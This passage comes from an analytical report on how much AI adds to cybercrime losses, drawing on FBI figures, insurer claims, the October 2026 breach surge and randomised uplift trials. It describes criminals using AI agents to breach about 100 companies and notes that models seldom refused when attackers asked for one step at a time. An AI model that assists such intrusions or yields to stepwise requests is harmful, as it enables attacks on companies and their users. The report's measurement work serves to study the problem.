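The intrusion row combines the five crime types that the FBI calls cyber threats: data breaches, malware, ransomware, botnets (networks of hijacked machines) and SIM swaps (hijacked phone numbers). Together they account for 0.7 percent of the $893 million. Sixteen ransomware complaints mentioned AI, and their recorded loss was zero.

Intrusions still account for a small share of the losses under a wider definition. Business email compromise and personal data breaches can also involve an intrusion, and adding them brings the total to about $55 million, or 6 percent. The FBI's breakdown leaves out 8,868 of the complaints that mention AI, with losses of about $95 million. Even if all of them involved intrusions, the share would be about 17 percent.

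The $893 million therefore mainly reflects losses from deception. It provides almost no evidence about the skills that testers measure when they have a model attack a simulated network. Victims of break-ins seldom see the attacker's tools, so the small intrusion figure does not show that hackers rarely use AI.

#### Too low and too high

Victims often can't tell whether AI was involved. Only 135 of 24,768 complaints about business email compromise mentioned it, although a fraudster can use a chatbot to write the email without leaving any sign. Total losses from investment fraud exceeded $8 billion, and the FBI argues that the gap between this total and the $632 million linked to AI shows that many victims don't realize the extent to which AI may be involved. That is plausible, but the gap would look the same if most of the fraudsters had not used AI.

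As a measure of counterfactual harm, the figure may instead be too high. Investment scams took billions of dollars before criminals had chatbots, and some of the people who lost the $893 million would have lost it to a human with a script. The two errors can be combined:

counterfactual harm = (reported AI loss ÷ share of AI-touched loss that victims notice) × attributable share

The table applies this to the $893 million with invented shares, assuming that every victim who mentioned AI was right about it.

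| Share of AI-touched loss that victims notice | Attributable share 5% | Attributable share 25% | Attributable share 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $0.09bn | $0.45bn | $0.89bn |
| 20% | $0.22bn | $1.12bn | $2.23bn |
| 10% | $0.45bn | $2.23bn | $4.47bn |

The highest result in the table is 50 times the lowest, and the FBI's data provide no basis for choosing between them. The reported $893 million appears in the table only because the two errors happen to cancel out in one cell.

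The FBI did not record mentions of AI in 2023 or 2024, so there is no trend in AI-related losses to examine either. It does have earlier figures for total losses, which rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022 and $20.9 billion in 2025. ChatGPT was released at the end of 2022. If losses had kept rising by the same dollar amount each year as between 2020 and 2022, they would have reached about $19.5 billion in 2025, $1.4 billion less than the actual figure. If they had kept rising by the same percentage each year, they would have reached almost $40 billion, nearly $19 billion more than the actual figure. Losses grew faster in percentage terms before ChatGPT's release than after it, which anyone attributing the later growth to AI would have to explain.

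### What insurers have seen

*AI Is Changing Cybercrime* (Woods, 2026) describes claims at Coalition, a cyber insurer. Overall claim frequency was fairly stable from 2022 through 2025. But claims for business email compromise, which Woods defines as an attacker gaining access to an email inbox, became 30 percent more frequent in late 2025 and kept rising into 2026. Coalition's *Risk Intelligence Briefing* (2026) draws on more than 110,000 policyholders, so the company has far more cases to compare than a study of individual incidents does.

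Coalition's yearly figures also show that the overall rate was stable. Coalition reported that claims frequency fell 7 percent in 2024. It then rose 3 percent in 2025, to 1.54 percent, according to Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture* (2026). The 2025 rate was therefore about 4 percent below that of 2023.

A stable yearly rate can hide a recent change. If email compromise makes up a third of claims and rises by 30 percent in the last quarter only, total claims for the year rise by 2.5 percent. Coalition's flat overall rate is therefore good evidence against a large effect of AI across all kinds of claims before late 2025, but weak evidence about what has happened since.

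Average claim sizes from different annual reports may not be comparable. Coalition put the average loss at $115,000 in its report on 2024 and at $116,000 in its report on 2025, but Risk & Insurance describes the second figure as a 19 percent fall, which implies a 2024 average of about $143,000. Coalition may have raised its 2024 figure as slow claims came in, or changed how it calculates the average. If late costs were the reason, the 2025 figure may rise too, and the fall may turn out to be smaller than 19 percent.

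A second insurer has seen the same rise in email fraud. Christine Mapes of Travelers said that claims for financial fraud and business email compromise were 57 percent more frequent in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, and made up about half of the company's cyber claims (Hemenway 2026, *AI Accelerates Cyber Threat Landscape, Poses New Risks for Insurers and Businesses*). The average size of claims had grown by about 30 percent since 2023. The rise in fraud claims is probably real, because two insurers with different customers are unlikely to see it by chance, but the cause is not clear from either insurer's figures.

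#### Whether EvilTokens fits the timing

Woods sees growing evidence that AI automation contributed to the rise. Email compromise used to take a lot of manual work, because criminals had to write the messages, steal the passwords and read through an inbox to find a payment worth diverting. AI can now do much of this. He gives the example of EvilTokens, a service that rents phishing tools to criminals.

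EvilTokens appeared in February 2026, so it can't have caused the 30 percent increase in late 2025. It may have added to the growth that followed, though probably only a little at first. Microsoft described the technique EvilTokens uses as an early sign in the first quarter of 2026, not yet on the scale of other phishing trends.

The service also depends less on AI than its description suggests. According to *EvilTokens* (Devendorf, 2026), the service abuses a Microsoft sign-in method that uses short codes to log people in on devices such as televisions. The criminal starts a login and sends the code to the victim, who enters it on Microsoft's real website and passes the usual security check. Microsoft then issues the criminal's device a token, a digital pass that keeps a user logged in. None of these steps needs AI. An AI model then summarises the stolen email so that the criminal can find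 something to exploit.

Other AI tools could still have driven the increase in 2025, as could changes in tactics that have little to do with AI. Mapes said criminals were increasingly stealing tokens and persuading victims to hand over access, where they used to send links. Microsoft counted about 10.7 million email compromise attacks in the first quarter of 2026 and found that most were simple, generic messages. But Coalition counted inboxes that criminals had entered, and those successful attacks may have been more sophisticated than the typical message in Microsoft's count.

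Coalition could test the AI explanation with its own files. If criminals now use AI to read stolen email, they should be sending the first fraudulent payment request sooner after a break-in than before, and exploiting more of the inboxes they enter.

### Allianz's four types of AI loss

The German insurer Allianz finds few confirmed losses from AI in its claims. LiveNews.co.nz's *Allianz* (2026), a copy of the company's press release, acknowledges that AI would not rank among the top 20 causes of loss for commercial insurers, although businesses ranked it second among their worries for 2026. Allianz says few losses are attributed to AI because they are hard to identify, and insurers often record them as claims for cyber incidents, crime, product liability or lawsuits against a company's directors and officers.

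Allianz sorts AI losses into four types:

| Type | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct AI loss | An AI system's own error is the main cause | A driver-assistance system allegedly fails to detect a vehicle, and a truck crashes |
| AI-related loss | AI is an important factor, but the loss comes from a wider business or legal problem | Shareholders sue a company for exaggerating its AI |
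| AI-accelerated loss | AI enables, enlarges or speeds up malicious activity | A criminal uses a deepfake to obtain a payment |
| AI-dependency loss | Something else causes the incident, but reliance on AI makes it longer or costlier | A retailer's warehouses fall back on paper when the platform running their AI fails |

Of the four types of loss, only AI-accelerated loss corresponds to harm from AI-assisted attacks. Allianz says the crash and shareholder cases could each cost insurers about $100 million (Hinton, 2026, *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says*). A total for all four types would therefore overstate AI-assisted crime, because it would include some very large losses that involve no criminal.

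Losses caused by a victim's dependence on AI are easy to mistake for harm caused by attackers' use of AI. Hinton describes a cyberattack that forced a large company's staff to process millions of dollars in transactions with pen and paper. Michael Daum, who leads Allianz's work on AI claims, thought the company's dependence on AI contributed more to the loss than the attack did. Even if the attackers used AI, the loss might have been just as large without it.

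Daum calls the confirmed losses "almost certainly just the tip of the iceberg". Allianz, which sells insurance against these risks, describes in *AI Risk* a large "grey area" of incidents in which AI probably played a role that nobody can prove. This is a reasonable warning against treating a low count as a low risk, but the count would also be low if AI had caused few losses. Claims that don't record whether AI was used can't show which explanation is right.

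Allianz says in its press release that a ransomware attack "enhanced" by AI can cost 1,000 times as much if it reaches data theft and encryption as an incident that the victim detects and contains early. This ratio measures the value of early detection and does not compare attacks with and without AI.

### Two frauds with good records

Early in 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, joined a video call with what appeared to be the company's chief financial officer and other colleagues. These participants were deepfakes, AI-made imitations of real people. The employee sent the criminals HK$200 million ($25.6 million) in 15 transfers and discovered the fraud only after checking with the company (Fortune (2024)).

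Few AI-assisted crimes have clearer facts. The transfers establish the amount and the method, and the AI-touched loss is the whole $25.6 million. There is also some evidence of what the AI contributed, because the employee was suspicious at first but set those suspicions aside before paying. If the video call changed the employee's mind, the fraud might well have failed with email alone.

It is still unclear from this one case what would have happened without the deepfake. A skilled impostor on the telephone might have been convincing enough, and business email compromise complaints that never mention AI reported about $3 billion in losses in 2025. On the other hand, $25.6 million is about 200 times the average loss in those complaints, so the deepfake may have brought in far more than an ordinary fraud would have.

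The Arup case is also no guide to how common such frauds are, because it became famous for being large and new. Arup's loss equals 85 percent of the $30.3 million that the FBI recorded in 2025 for all 135 email compromise complaints mentioning AI. In November 2026 US prosecutors accused three people of using AI to impersonate executives and defraud companies of nearly $130 million (ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026)). If the charges are true, the three took more than four times the FBI's 2025 total.

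It is also unclear which statistics should include the Arup fraud. A spokeswoman said the fraud had not affected the company's internal systems, according to ENR's *Engineer Arup Is Identified as Deepfake Phishing Scheme Victim*. A count of data breaches would therefore exclude it, and an insurer's count of cyber claims might too.

In a smaller 2026 case from Coalition, an employee joined a Microsoft Teams call in which a deepfake of the parent company's chief executive described a confidential acquisition in Asia. The employee signed a fake non-disclosure agreement, confirmed the payment instructions with a nonexistent law firm, and sent $190,000 to a bank account in Hong Kong. Woods uses the case to illustrate how AI makes sophisticated fraud possible.

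The deepfake was one of several deceptions. The secrecy of the deal gave the employee a reason not to ask colleagues, and the fake law firm satisfied the check that should have stopped the payment. Criminals could arrange both without AI, and either may have been as necessary to the fraud as the deepfake.

An insurer, Coalition, handled this case, unlike Arup's. Coalition has files on thousands of other claims, including frauds by criminals who used only email or a telephone. It could compare how often each kind of approach got past a payment check, and how much it cost, but only if it knew which claims involved AI.

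### One more field on a claim form

Hinton reports that most insurers are not yet set up to track claims involving AI, though Allianz is building a system to do so across all its types of insurance. Insurers could start by adding a single field that records whether the attacker used AI, with four possible answers: there is direct evidence, such as a recording or recovered malware that calls a model; someone suspects it; someone looked and found no sign; or nobody looked.

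The last two answers must be separate because a yes-or-no box would put both under "no". This is roughly what happens in the FBI's data, where a complaint either mentions AI or doesn't.

Suppose an insurer has 200 claims for business email compromise. Of these, 20 have direct evidence of AI use, 60 were checked and showed none, and 120 were never checked. If the checks were accurate, AI was involved in between 10 percent (20 claims) and 70 percent (140 claims). The insurer can narrow this range cheaply by investigating a random sample of the 120 unchecked claims. If it investigates 30 and finds AI in six, the best estimate is that 24 of the 120 involved AI, which brings the total to 44 of the 200 claims, or 22 percent. Allowing for sampling error, the true share is probably between about 16 and 32 percent.

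If the insurer recorded the field every year, it could see whether the share of claims involving AI was growing and in which kinds of fraud. Random checks would help separate a real increase from growing awareness, since investigators would examine the sampled claims whether or not the victim suspected AI. Multiplying the share by the amounts paid would give the AI-related loss among insured firms, but a few very large claims could make up much of that total, so the insurer should also report the median and the largest cases.

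The field would supply information that comparison studies need and almost never have, though it would not measure counterfactual harm by itself. If an AI company shut criminals out of a popular model, an insurer could see whether claims involving AI fell afterwards and whether ordinary frauds rose in their place.

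## Whether AI caused the rise in breaches of October 2026

Reports of break-ins jumped in October 2026, which people in the security industry called "Black October". Few insurers were recording attackers' use of AI at the time, so attempts to find the cause relied mainly on totals. The Daily Dot's *Is AI Making Cyberattacks Harder To Stop?* (2026) describes the alarm on online forums, where users listed newly found software flaws alongside actual break-ins. One of those break-ins, in which attackers tampered with the update servers of the backup program AOMEI Backupper, took place between April and July. Counting the items in October's news would therefore not give the number of attacks that month.

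### Reuters' survey of 16 firms

Reuters published better figures on 30 November, from a survey of 16 incident response, technology and insurance firms. Most saw a sharp rise in breaches in October, and many put the rise between 30 and 100 percent, according to Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026).

| Firm | What it counted | Change in October 2026 | Compared with |
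|---|---|---|---|
| Sygnia | Cyberattacks | tripled | October 2025 |
| Cisco | Incidents | more than doubled | its 2026 average |
| Kroll | Incidents | +72% | October 2025 |
| Arctic Wolf, eSentire, Veeam | Incidents or critical cases | up about two-thirds | October 2025 or another comparable period |
| LevelBlue | Incidents | +60% | October 2025 |
| Rapid7 | Incidents | +41% | October 2025 |
| Booz Allen | Incidents | +27% | October 2025 |
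| Sophos | Incidents | flat | October 2025 |
| Huntress | Incidents | flat | October 2025 |
| GuidePoint | Calls from regular customers for response teams | fivefold | no period given |
| Wiz | Requests to investigate suspected breaches | threefold | no period given |

Seven firms gave their own figure for the change since October 2025, and the median is a 41 percent rise. Kobie (2026) opened *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity* with the claim that breaches had doubled, which is the top of Reuters' range. Calculating an industry-wide average would require the underlying case counts. If one firm went from 10 cases to 30 and another stayed at 1,000, their combined caseload would grow by only 2 percent.

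Steady growth can produce a large rise over a year without a jump in October. Christiaan Beek of Rapid7 described "a year-long climb in volume", and growth of 2.9 percent a month is enough to produce a 41 percent rise over 12 months. Cisco's figure is better evidence of a sudden increase, because its October caseload was more than double its 2026 average. The same steady growth would have put October only about 15 percent above the average for the preceding nine months.

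Beek was wary of the idea that hackers with AI were overwhelming defenders, because the number of severe incidents Rapid7 handled had stayed level while minor intrusions rose. When only minor intrusions increase, total harm grows more slowly than the number of incidents. Suppose a firm normally handles 10 severe incidents a month, costing victims $2 million each, and 90 minor ones, costing $50,000 each. The total is $24.5 million. If its caseload grows by 41 percent and all the new incidents are minor, the total rises to about $26.6 million, an increase of 8 percent.

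The shortage of responders distorted the counts in both directions. Sygnia's chief executive, Guy Segal, said the company turned away as many victims on 29 October as it had from January to June. A firm with no spare staff can't take on more cases, so its caseload understates the rise. Counts of requests overstate it, because a victim that calls five firms to find a free one is counted five times. This probably happened often. *Cyberattack responders are booked up as agentic AI attacks surge* (Hogg, 2026) describes how Greg Davison spent a weekend taking calls from companies under attack, then found that the response firms he called were at capacity.

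Longer cases may also have contributed to the shortage. Sophos handled no more incidents than a year earlier, but its billable hours rose by 23 percent.

### Marsh's count of 105 incidents against 48

Clients of the insurance broker Marsh reported 105 cyber incidents in the last two weeks of October and 48 in the last two weeks of May, according to Insurance Journal's *AI Advances Coincide With Sharp Rise in Cyber Incidents, Marsh Data Shows* (2026). If incidents occur independently and at random, the uncertainty depends only on the two counts:

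ratio = 105 ÷ 48 = 2.19

95% interval = 2.19 × e^(±1.96 × √(1/105 + 1/48)) = 1.6 to 3.1

Chance is unlikely to explain the gap. If the underlying rate had been the same in both fortnights, a gap this large would occur less than once in 100,000 tries.

However, incidents are not independent if one attacker or one software flaw affects many clients at once. If every underlying event affects *k* clients, the margin of error grows by a factor of √*k*.

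| Clients hit by each event | 95% interval for the ratio |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 to 3.1 |
| 3 | 1.2 to 4.0 |
| 5 | 1.02 to 4.7 |
| 10 | 0.7 to 6.4 |

If each event hits more than about five clients, the interval includes 1, so the two fortnights could have had the same underlying rate of events. A few big campaigns could have the same effect. A single campaign that hit 40 of Marsh's clients would account for 70 percent of the 57 extra incidents. Those clients would be just as badly off, but analysts could not infer that attacks in general had become more common.

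If Marsh compared the busiest fortnight of the year with the quietest, that choice would explain some of the gap, but it would not usually produce a ratio of 2.2. With a steady average of 75 incidents per fortnight, the busiest of about 21 fortnights would typically have only 1.6 times as many as the quietest by chance. The May fortnight also included the Memorial Day holiday in the United States. If clients report incidents only on working days, the ratio per working day is about 2.0.

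These calculations don't show what caused the rise. Meredith Schnur, who leads Marsh's cyber practice in the US and Canada, said AI could be linked to "a significant number" of the incidents, because there were signs that attackers were using it to find weaknesses. Her statement covers incidents that involved AI, whether or not AI caused them. If AI caused all 57 extra incidents, those would account for 54 percent of the October total. Its share could be higher only if it was already causing some of the incidents in May.

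### The case for AI

The best evidence that AI contributed comes from individual campaigns. *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) describes a hacker who used AI agents to target more than 1,200 websites, starting on 25 September. Over the next few weeks, the agents broke into about 100 companies, including the farm equipment maker Deere and the engine maker Cummins. The hacker paid about $5,000 to use models from DeepSeek and Anthropic, or roughly $50 per breach.

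A person spending two hours on each website would have needed 2,400 hours, more than a year of full-time work, to attempt the same attacks. Ordinary scanning software could have done some of that work, so other criminals might have broken into some of the 100 companies anyway. But one person probably could not have broken into so many companies in a few weeks at that price without AI.

*Black October is causing *billions* in damages per PER DAY* (Mark, 2026) reposts a list of incidents that includes an even larger campaign. According to the list, the security company CrowdStrike found that Chinese state hackers had used AI agents against more than 200 organisations in 11 days and had broken into about 140. This account is second-hand, but if it is roughly right, the two campaigns had about 240 victims between them. Campaigns of that size could noticeably raise the caseloads of the firms in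 Reuters' survey.

AI agents also caused measurable losses. On 18 October the founder of OpenCode, an AI coding platform, said that an autonomous model had been attacking its systems for 48 hours. The attackers got into the accounts of 1.4 percent of its users, and some people lost as much as $1,700.

Cheap agents would also explain why minor incidents rose while severe ones did not. When a breach costs a criminal only $50, they can profit from victims who would not have been worth a person's time. Hengesbaugh's *Thought for the week* cites a Wall Street Journal article arguing that companies' networks were already full of old weaknesses and that AI lets hackers find and attack them faster than security teams can respond.

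The harm may have been limited by how quickly criminals could complete the later stages of an attack, such as collecting a ransom. Segal said that when one American company agreed to pay, the criminals replied that they were too busy and would return when they had capacity. This anecdote is weak evidence, but it suggests that AI speeds up break-ins more than the work of making money from them.

Governments also blamed AI for particular attacks. Kobie reports that Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said attackers had used AI against the Department for Work and Pensions in November, and that Canada's government said AI attacks had hit its digital infrastructure. These statements and the NCSC's observation of a marked rise since September support the view that AI-assisted attacks were common by late 2026, but they don't include a count of extra attacks.

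### Other explanations

#### Flaws that defenders found

In October, researchers using AI models found two flaws, together called PHP2Shell, in PHP, the programming language behind an estimated 70 percent of websites. The flaws were about ten years old. Some European governments took websites offline on 21 October as a precaution. Lake (2026) reports in *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’* that CISA had seen no attacks using the flaws by then, but that it added them to its list of exploited flaws on 26 October. Claessens (2026) reports in *Node2Shell* that by 28 October attackers were also exploiting Node2Shell, a critical flaw in the widely used software Node.js and .NET.

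PHP2Shell came too late to explain much of a rise over the whole month. If attackers began using it on 21 October, daily incidents would have had to average about 2.7 times the normal level over the remaining 11 days to raise October's total by 60 percent. It could more easily have contributed to Marsh's count, which covered only the last two weeks.

Whether PHP2Shell counts as harm from AI depends on whether we compare it with a world where only attackers lack AI or one where nobody has it. Once the flaws were public, an attacker could exploit them with an ordinary script, so taking AI away from attackers might have prevented none of the damage. Without any AI, the researchers might not have found the flaws in October, in which case the attacks that followed would not have happened then. But an attacker might have found the flaws later, before any patch existed, and done more damage, so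 the researchers' use of AI may have reduced the harm in the long run.

#### Publicity

Alarming headlines lead companies to check their systems and report problems they would otherwise have missed or ignored. The effect on a count is

recorded rise = true rise × rise in the share of incidents that victims report

Publicity alone could explain Marsh's ratio of 2.19 only if clients reported no more than 46 percent of their incidents in May, because the share can't exceed 100 percent. That is possible, especially for minor incidents, but almost every client would have had to report everything in October. A smaller effect is more plausible. If publicity raised reporting by 30 percent, Marsh would have expected about 62 incidents in late October without any increase in attacks, which would leave 43 extra incidents instead of 57.

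Publicity would mostly add minor incidents, since companies rarely overlook severe ones. Cheap AI agents would also mostly add minor incidents, so Rapid7's steady count of severe incidents doesn't favor either explanation.

#### Firms with something to sell

Nearly every firm in the survey sells protection against attacks, and Marsh arranges insurance against them, so all of them benefit if customers are worried. They had the same interest in October 2025, so that interest would distort a year-on-year comparison only if it changed what they counted or which figures they released. Palo Alto Networks, for example, described a surge in attacks but gave no incident figures. Reuters also surveyed insurers, which check losses before they pay, but its story gives no figures from them.

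Sophos and Huntress sell security too, but both reported flat counts. Firms also lose revenue when they turn customers away. Commercial interest may have made the rise look larger, but it is unlikely to account for all of it.

#### The time of year

Attacks and reports may be more common in autumn than in spring, which would raise Marsh's ratio and perhaps Cisco's. Seasonal differences can't explain the rises reported by Sygnia, Kroll, LevelBlue, Rapid7 and Booz Allen, because those firms compared October with the previous October. But other changes during that year could have contributed, such as the growth in email fraud claims that insurers had seen since late 2025.

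### More flaws, and more exploited flaws

If AI helped attackers exploit software flaws, more flaws should have turned up in real attacks. The security company VulnCheck catalogues flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 newly recorded flaws in 2026 by 13 November, more than twice the 48,150 that another tracker recorded for all of 2025. VulnCheck listed 1,363 as exploited in 2026, or about 1.4 percent. The share was also 1.4 percent in the first half of the year, according to *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026).

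If the total number of flaws doubles and the share that are exploited stays steady, about twice as many flaws are exploited. The table shows this happening during 2026. The figures for the second period are the totals on 13 November minus those for the first half of the year, and the 2025 count of exploited flaws comes from VulnCheck (2026).

| Period | Recorded flaws | Exploited flaws | Exploited share | Exploited flaws a month |
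|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 48,150 | 884 | 1.8% | 74 |
| January–June 2026 | about 35,000 | 495 | 1.4% | 83 |
| 1 July–13 November 2026 | about 65,000 | 868 | 1.3% | about 190 |

If VulnCheck counted the same way throughout 2026, the monthly number of exploited flaws more than doubled after June. The rise over 2025 is smaller because the share was higher that year. By mid-November, the 2026 count was about 1.5 times the 2025 total, and at the year's average pace it would reach about 1.8 times that total by the end of December.

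Other catalogues also show increases. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, reports that additions to CISA's list rose 37 percent on the year, while recorded flaws rose 105 percent. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google's researchers counted 141 flaws that were both disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The researchers attributed the increase mainly to attackers making faster use of flaws that already had patches, and thought AI might be helping attackers work out from a patch how to exploit the flaw. If so, AI would be contributing to the increase without attackers having to discover new flaws.

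The size of these catalogues also depends on who is looking for attacks. In November VulnCheck published a large batch of flaws in OpenEMR, a medical records program, and set up decoy servers running it in seven countries. Baines (2026) reports in *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* that the decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks in 23 days. Attacks on decoys harm nobody, but VulnCheck added eight exploited flaws to its catalogue as a result. None of the eight appeared on CISA's list.

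The number of recorded flaws has a similar weakness. According to Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks both counts, the number rose partly because more organisations gained the right to register flaws. The site therefore never divides one count by the other. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck still thinks AI-assisted searching accounts for most of the 2026 increase.

Even an accurate count of exploited flaws would not measure breaches, because attackers can use one flaw against thousands of victims or only one. Flaws found with AI also don't seem unusually dangerous. Garrity identified 1,061 of them by mid-2026, and attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3 percent, about the same share as for all flaws. VulnCheck's data support the view that attackers had more ways to break in during the second half of 2026, but they don't show how many companies attackers broke into in October or whether those attackers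 used AI.

### The claim of "billions in damages per day"

A widely shared claim put the damage from Black October at billions of dollars a day. Mark's post of 2 November on the Investment Watch Blog copies a tweet by someone who was keeping a running list of incidents. The claim comes with a count of 129 incidents in ten days, but no total for losses.

Of the nine incidents at the top of the list, only the Binance theft has a loss in dollars, $6.3 billion. Spread over ten days, that is $630 million a day, or about $345 million after subtracting the assets that Binance and its partners froze. Even an average of $2 billion a day would require the other 128 incidents to have cost a total of $13.7 billion. Some of them can't have cost victims anything. One entry describes flaws that an Anthropic model found in the Chrome browser, which the list labels as lab work that nobody had used in an attack.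 Another describes 220 million Vietnamese airline records that researchers had found exposed online in June.

The number could be about right as an estimate of the damage from all cybercrime. Worldwide damage without AI is estimated at $500 billion a year, or about $1.4 billion a day, with a 90 percent interval of $0.3 billion to $2.7 billion a day. So cybercrime might cost more than a billion dollars on any ordinary day. There is no known basis for treating the number as the damage added in October, let alone the damage added by AI.

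### Data that would identify the cause

AI agents probably caused some of the October rise, since one campaign had about 100 victims. The published counts can't show whether the agents caused a tenth of the extra incidents or most of them. The following records would narrow the range, and the firms in Reuters' survey already hold many of them.

| Record | Result that would point to attackers' AI | Result that would point elsewhere |
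|---|---|---|
| Date of each break-in, not just the date of the report | Many break-ins began in October | Many began months earlier and came to light through publicity |
| The flaw or stolen password the attacker used | The rise covers many old weaknesses | The rise is mostly among users of PHP or Node.js after 21 October |
| Reports of lost laptops and misdirected emails | These stayed level | These rose as well |
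| Names of victims, matched across firms | Few duplicates | Many victims called several firms |
| Loss per incident | Total losses rose with the count | The extra incidents cost little |

Lost laptops would be an especially useful comparison group for difference-in-differences, because attackers' AI has no effect on how many laptops people lose. If reports of lost laptops also rose by 30 percent in October, publicity probably raised reports of break-ins by a similar amount.

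Investigators would also need to find out whether attackers used AI in a random sample of incidents from both periods. Suppose attackers used AI in 8 of Marsh's 48 incidents in May and 65 of the 105 in October. Incidents without AI would have stayed at 40, and the whole rise would consist of AI-assisted attacks. If attackers instead used AI in 85 of the October incidents, those without AI would have fallen from 40 to 20. AI-assisted incidents would have risen by 77 and the total by only 57, which would suggest that about 20 of the AI-assisted incidents had replaced attacks that criminals would have carried out anyway.

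## What controlled trials show about AI's help to attackers

Even if investigators knew which attackers used AI in October 2026, comparing them with the rest would be a poor way to measure how much it helped, because attackers choose whether to use it. Hacking contests have the same problem. According to Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*, 17 of the top 25 teams at a 2026 contest run by the training company Hack The Box used AI agents, while most of the teams that needed help did not. The agents may have helped teams reach the top 25, or strong teams may have been quicker to adopt them.

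Suppose 100 strong hackers solve 80 percent of a contest's problems without AI, 100 weak ones solve 20 percent, and AI adds 10 percentage points for anyone who uses it. If 70 of the strong hackers and 10 of the weak ones use AI, the users solve 82.5 percent on average and everyone else 35 percent. The gap is 47.5 points, nearly five times the true effect.

A randomised controlled trial avoids this problem because chance decides who gets AI. The two groups then have about the same skill, experience and motivation, and any chance differences tend to shrink as the groups get larger. This holds even for traits that nobody measured. The calculation is simple:

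effect of access to AI = average result with AI − average result without AI

In a controlled trial, the group without AI provides the comparison that was missing for Natanz and October 2026. But researchers can't let participants attack real companies, so they build practice networks. The participants work for a fee, with no chance of stealing money or going to prison. Attacks on these networks cause no real losses, so a trial can measure uplift but not harm.

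### The RAND trial

Researchers have compared hackers with and without AI since at least June 2023. In an experiment that month, described in DFRLab's *Hacking with AI* (2024), people with varying experience played cyber war games using either ChatGPT or search engines. The AI Security Institute later commissioned a randomised trial from RAND, a nonprofit research organisation, of how much AI helps people who are not expert hackers. The trial ran from September 2025 to January 2026. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 157 participants, about half of whom had AI.

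The participants included novices and more technical people, some with a background in cybersecurity. They attempted three attack chains, each a series of challenges that made up a complete attack. The challenges covered network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. Participants had eight hours. Those with AI used it as a chatbot, and the models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

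| Result | Novices | Technical participants |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in completion of the easiest chain with AI | 18 points | 5 points |
| Speed of those who completed a challenge, compared with the group without AI | 2.2 times as fast | 1.4 times as fast |

The estimated effects of AI on completing whole chains were generally not statistically significant, and neither were the differences in speed. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI.

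AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some basic skills, or the motivation to continue. If the same happens outside the laboratory, AI may increase the number of attackers and their persistence more than their success rate at difficult steps. The trial can't show how many people would take up hacking, because it recruited all its participants.

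Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40 percent of those needed three or more follow-up messages. The trial therefore measured the effect of chatbots with working safeguards. Attackers may gain more if they use a model without safeguards or have practice at avoiding refusals. The study *Script Kiddie Uplift* tested ten models and found that they rarely refused when users asked for one step at a time.

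### Why "not significant" does not mean "no effect"

A result is statistically significant, by the usual standard, if a difference at least that large would occur less than 5 percent of the time when AI had no effect. A small trial can easily miss a real effect. The smallest difference that a trial has an 80 percent chance of detecting is roughly

2.8 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

where p₁ and p₂ are the completion rates without and with AI, and n is the number of people in each group. RAND's trial had about 78 people with AI and 78 without, but the results for novices and technical participants come from smaller groups. If the two tiers were equal in size, each comparison had about 39 people on either side. If half of the people without AI complete the task, a trial of that size can reliably detect only a difference of about 29 points.

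The table assumes the same 50 percent completion rate without AI.

| True gain from AI | Chance of detecting it with 39 people per group | People per group for an 80% chance | People per group for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 points | 83% | about 36 | about 60 |
| 18 points | 38% | about 113 | about 190 |
| 10 points | 14% | about 380 | about 640 |
| 5 points | 7% | about 1,560 | about 2,590 |

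If AI really raised novices' completion rate by 18 points, a trial this small would fail to detect the effect about 60 percent of the time. The 95 percent interval around the 18-point estimate would run from about −3 to +39 points, so AI could have made no difference or helped a great deal. For the technical participants, the interval around the 5-point estimate would run from about −17 to +27 points. These intervals would change only a little if the completion rate without AI were lower.

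The evidence that novices gained more than technical participants is weaker still. The two estimates differ by 13 points, with a margin of error of about ±31 points. Aguirre and colleagues rightly call this evidence limited.

Vaccaro and colleagues argue that uplift trials should have a 95 percent chance of detecting any effect large enough to matter for safety, because overlooking a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. Their example of such an effect is a fivefold improvement. That threshold suits only difficult tasks, since AI can't raise the completion rate fivefold when half the people already succeed without it.

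They also recommend equivalence tests for claims that AI makes little difference. The researcher chooses a margin in advance, say 10 points either way, and checks whether the 90 percent interval lies entirely inside it. With 39 people per group and a 50 percent completion rate, the interval extends about 19 points in each direction, so the trial would fail this test even if both groups had the same completion rate.

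#### Tasks that almost nobody completes

RAND's harder chains produced too few successes to show much about the size of AI's effect. Even if none of 39 people completes a task, the true success rate could be as high as about 7 percent, which would be serious if thousands of people were trying.

A biology trial had the same problem. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that 5.2 percent of novices with AI completed a set of laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those with only the internet. The trial had 153 participants, so four people with AI and five without it completed the tasks. That result is consistent with anything from AI lowering the completion rate by roughly 9 points to AI raising it by 6. A 6-point increase would nearly double the rate.

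Counting completed steps gives researchers more information than recording only whether people finished. In the *Script Kiddie Uplift* study, 38 novices made 101 attempts at eight scenarios. Those with AI-written code got 0.88 steps further on average than those with only the internet, with a 95 percent interval from 0.16 to 1.71. This is fairly good evidence that AI helped, but an attacker who gets one step further and then fails may cause no loss.

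### Why the speed of finishers can mislead

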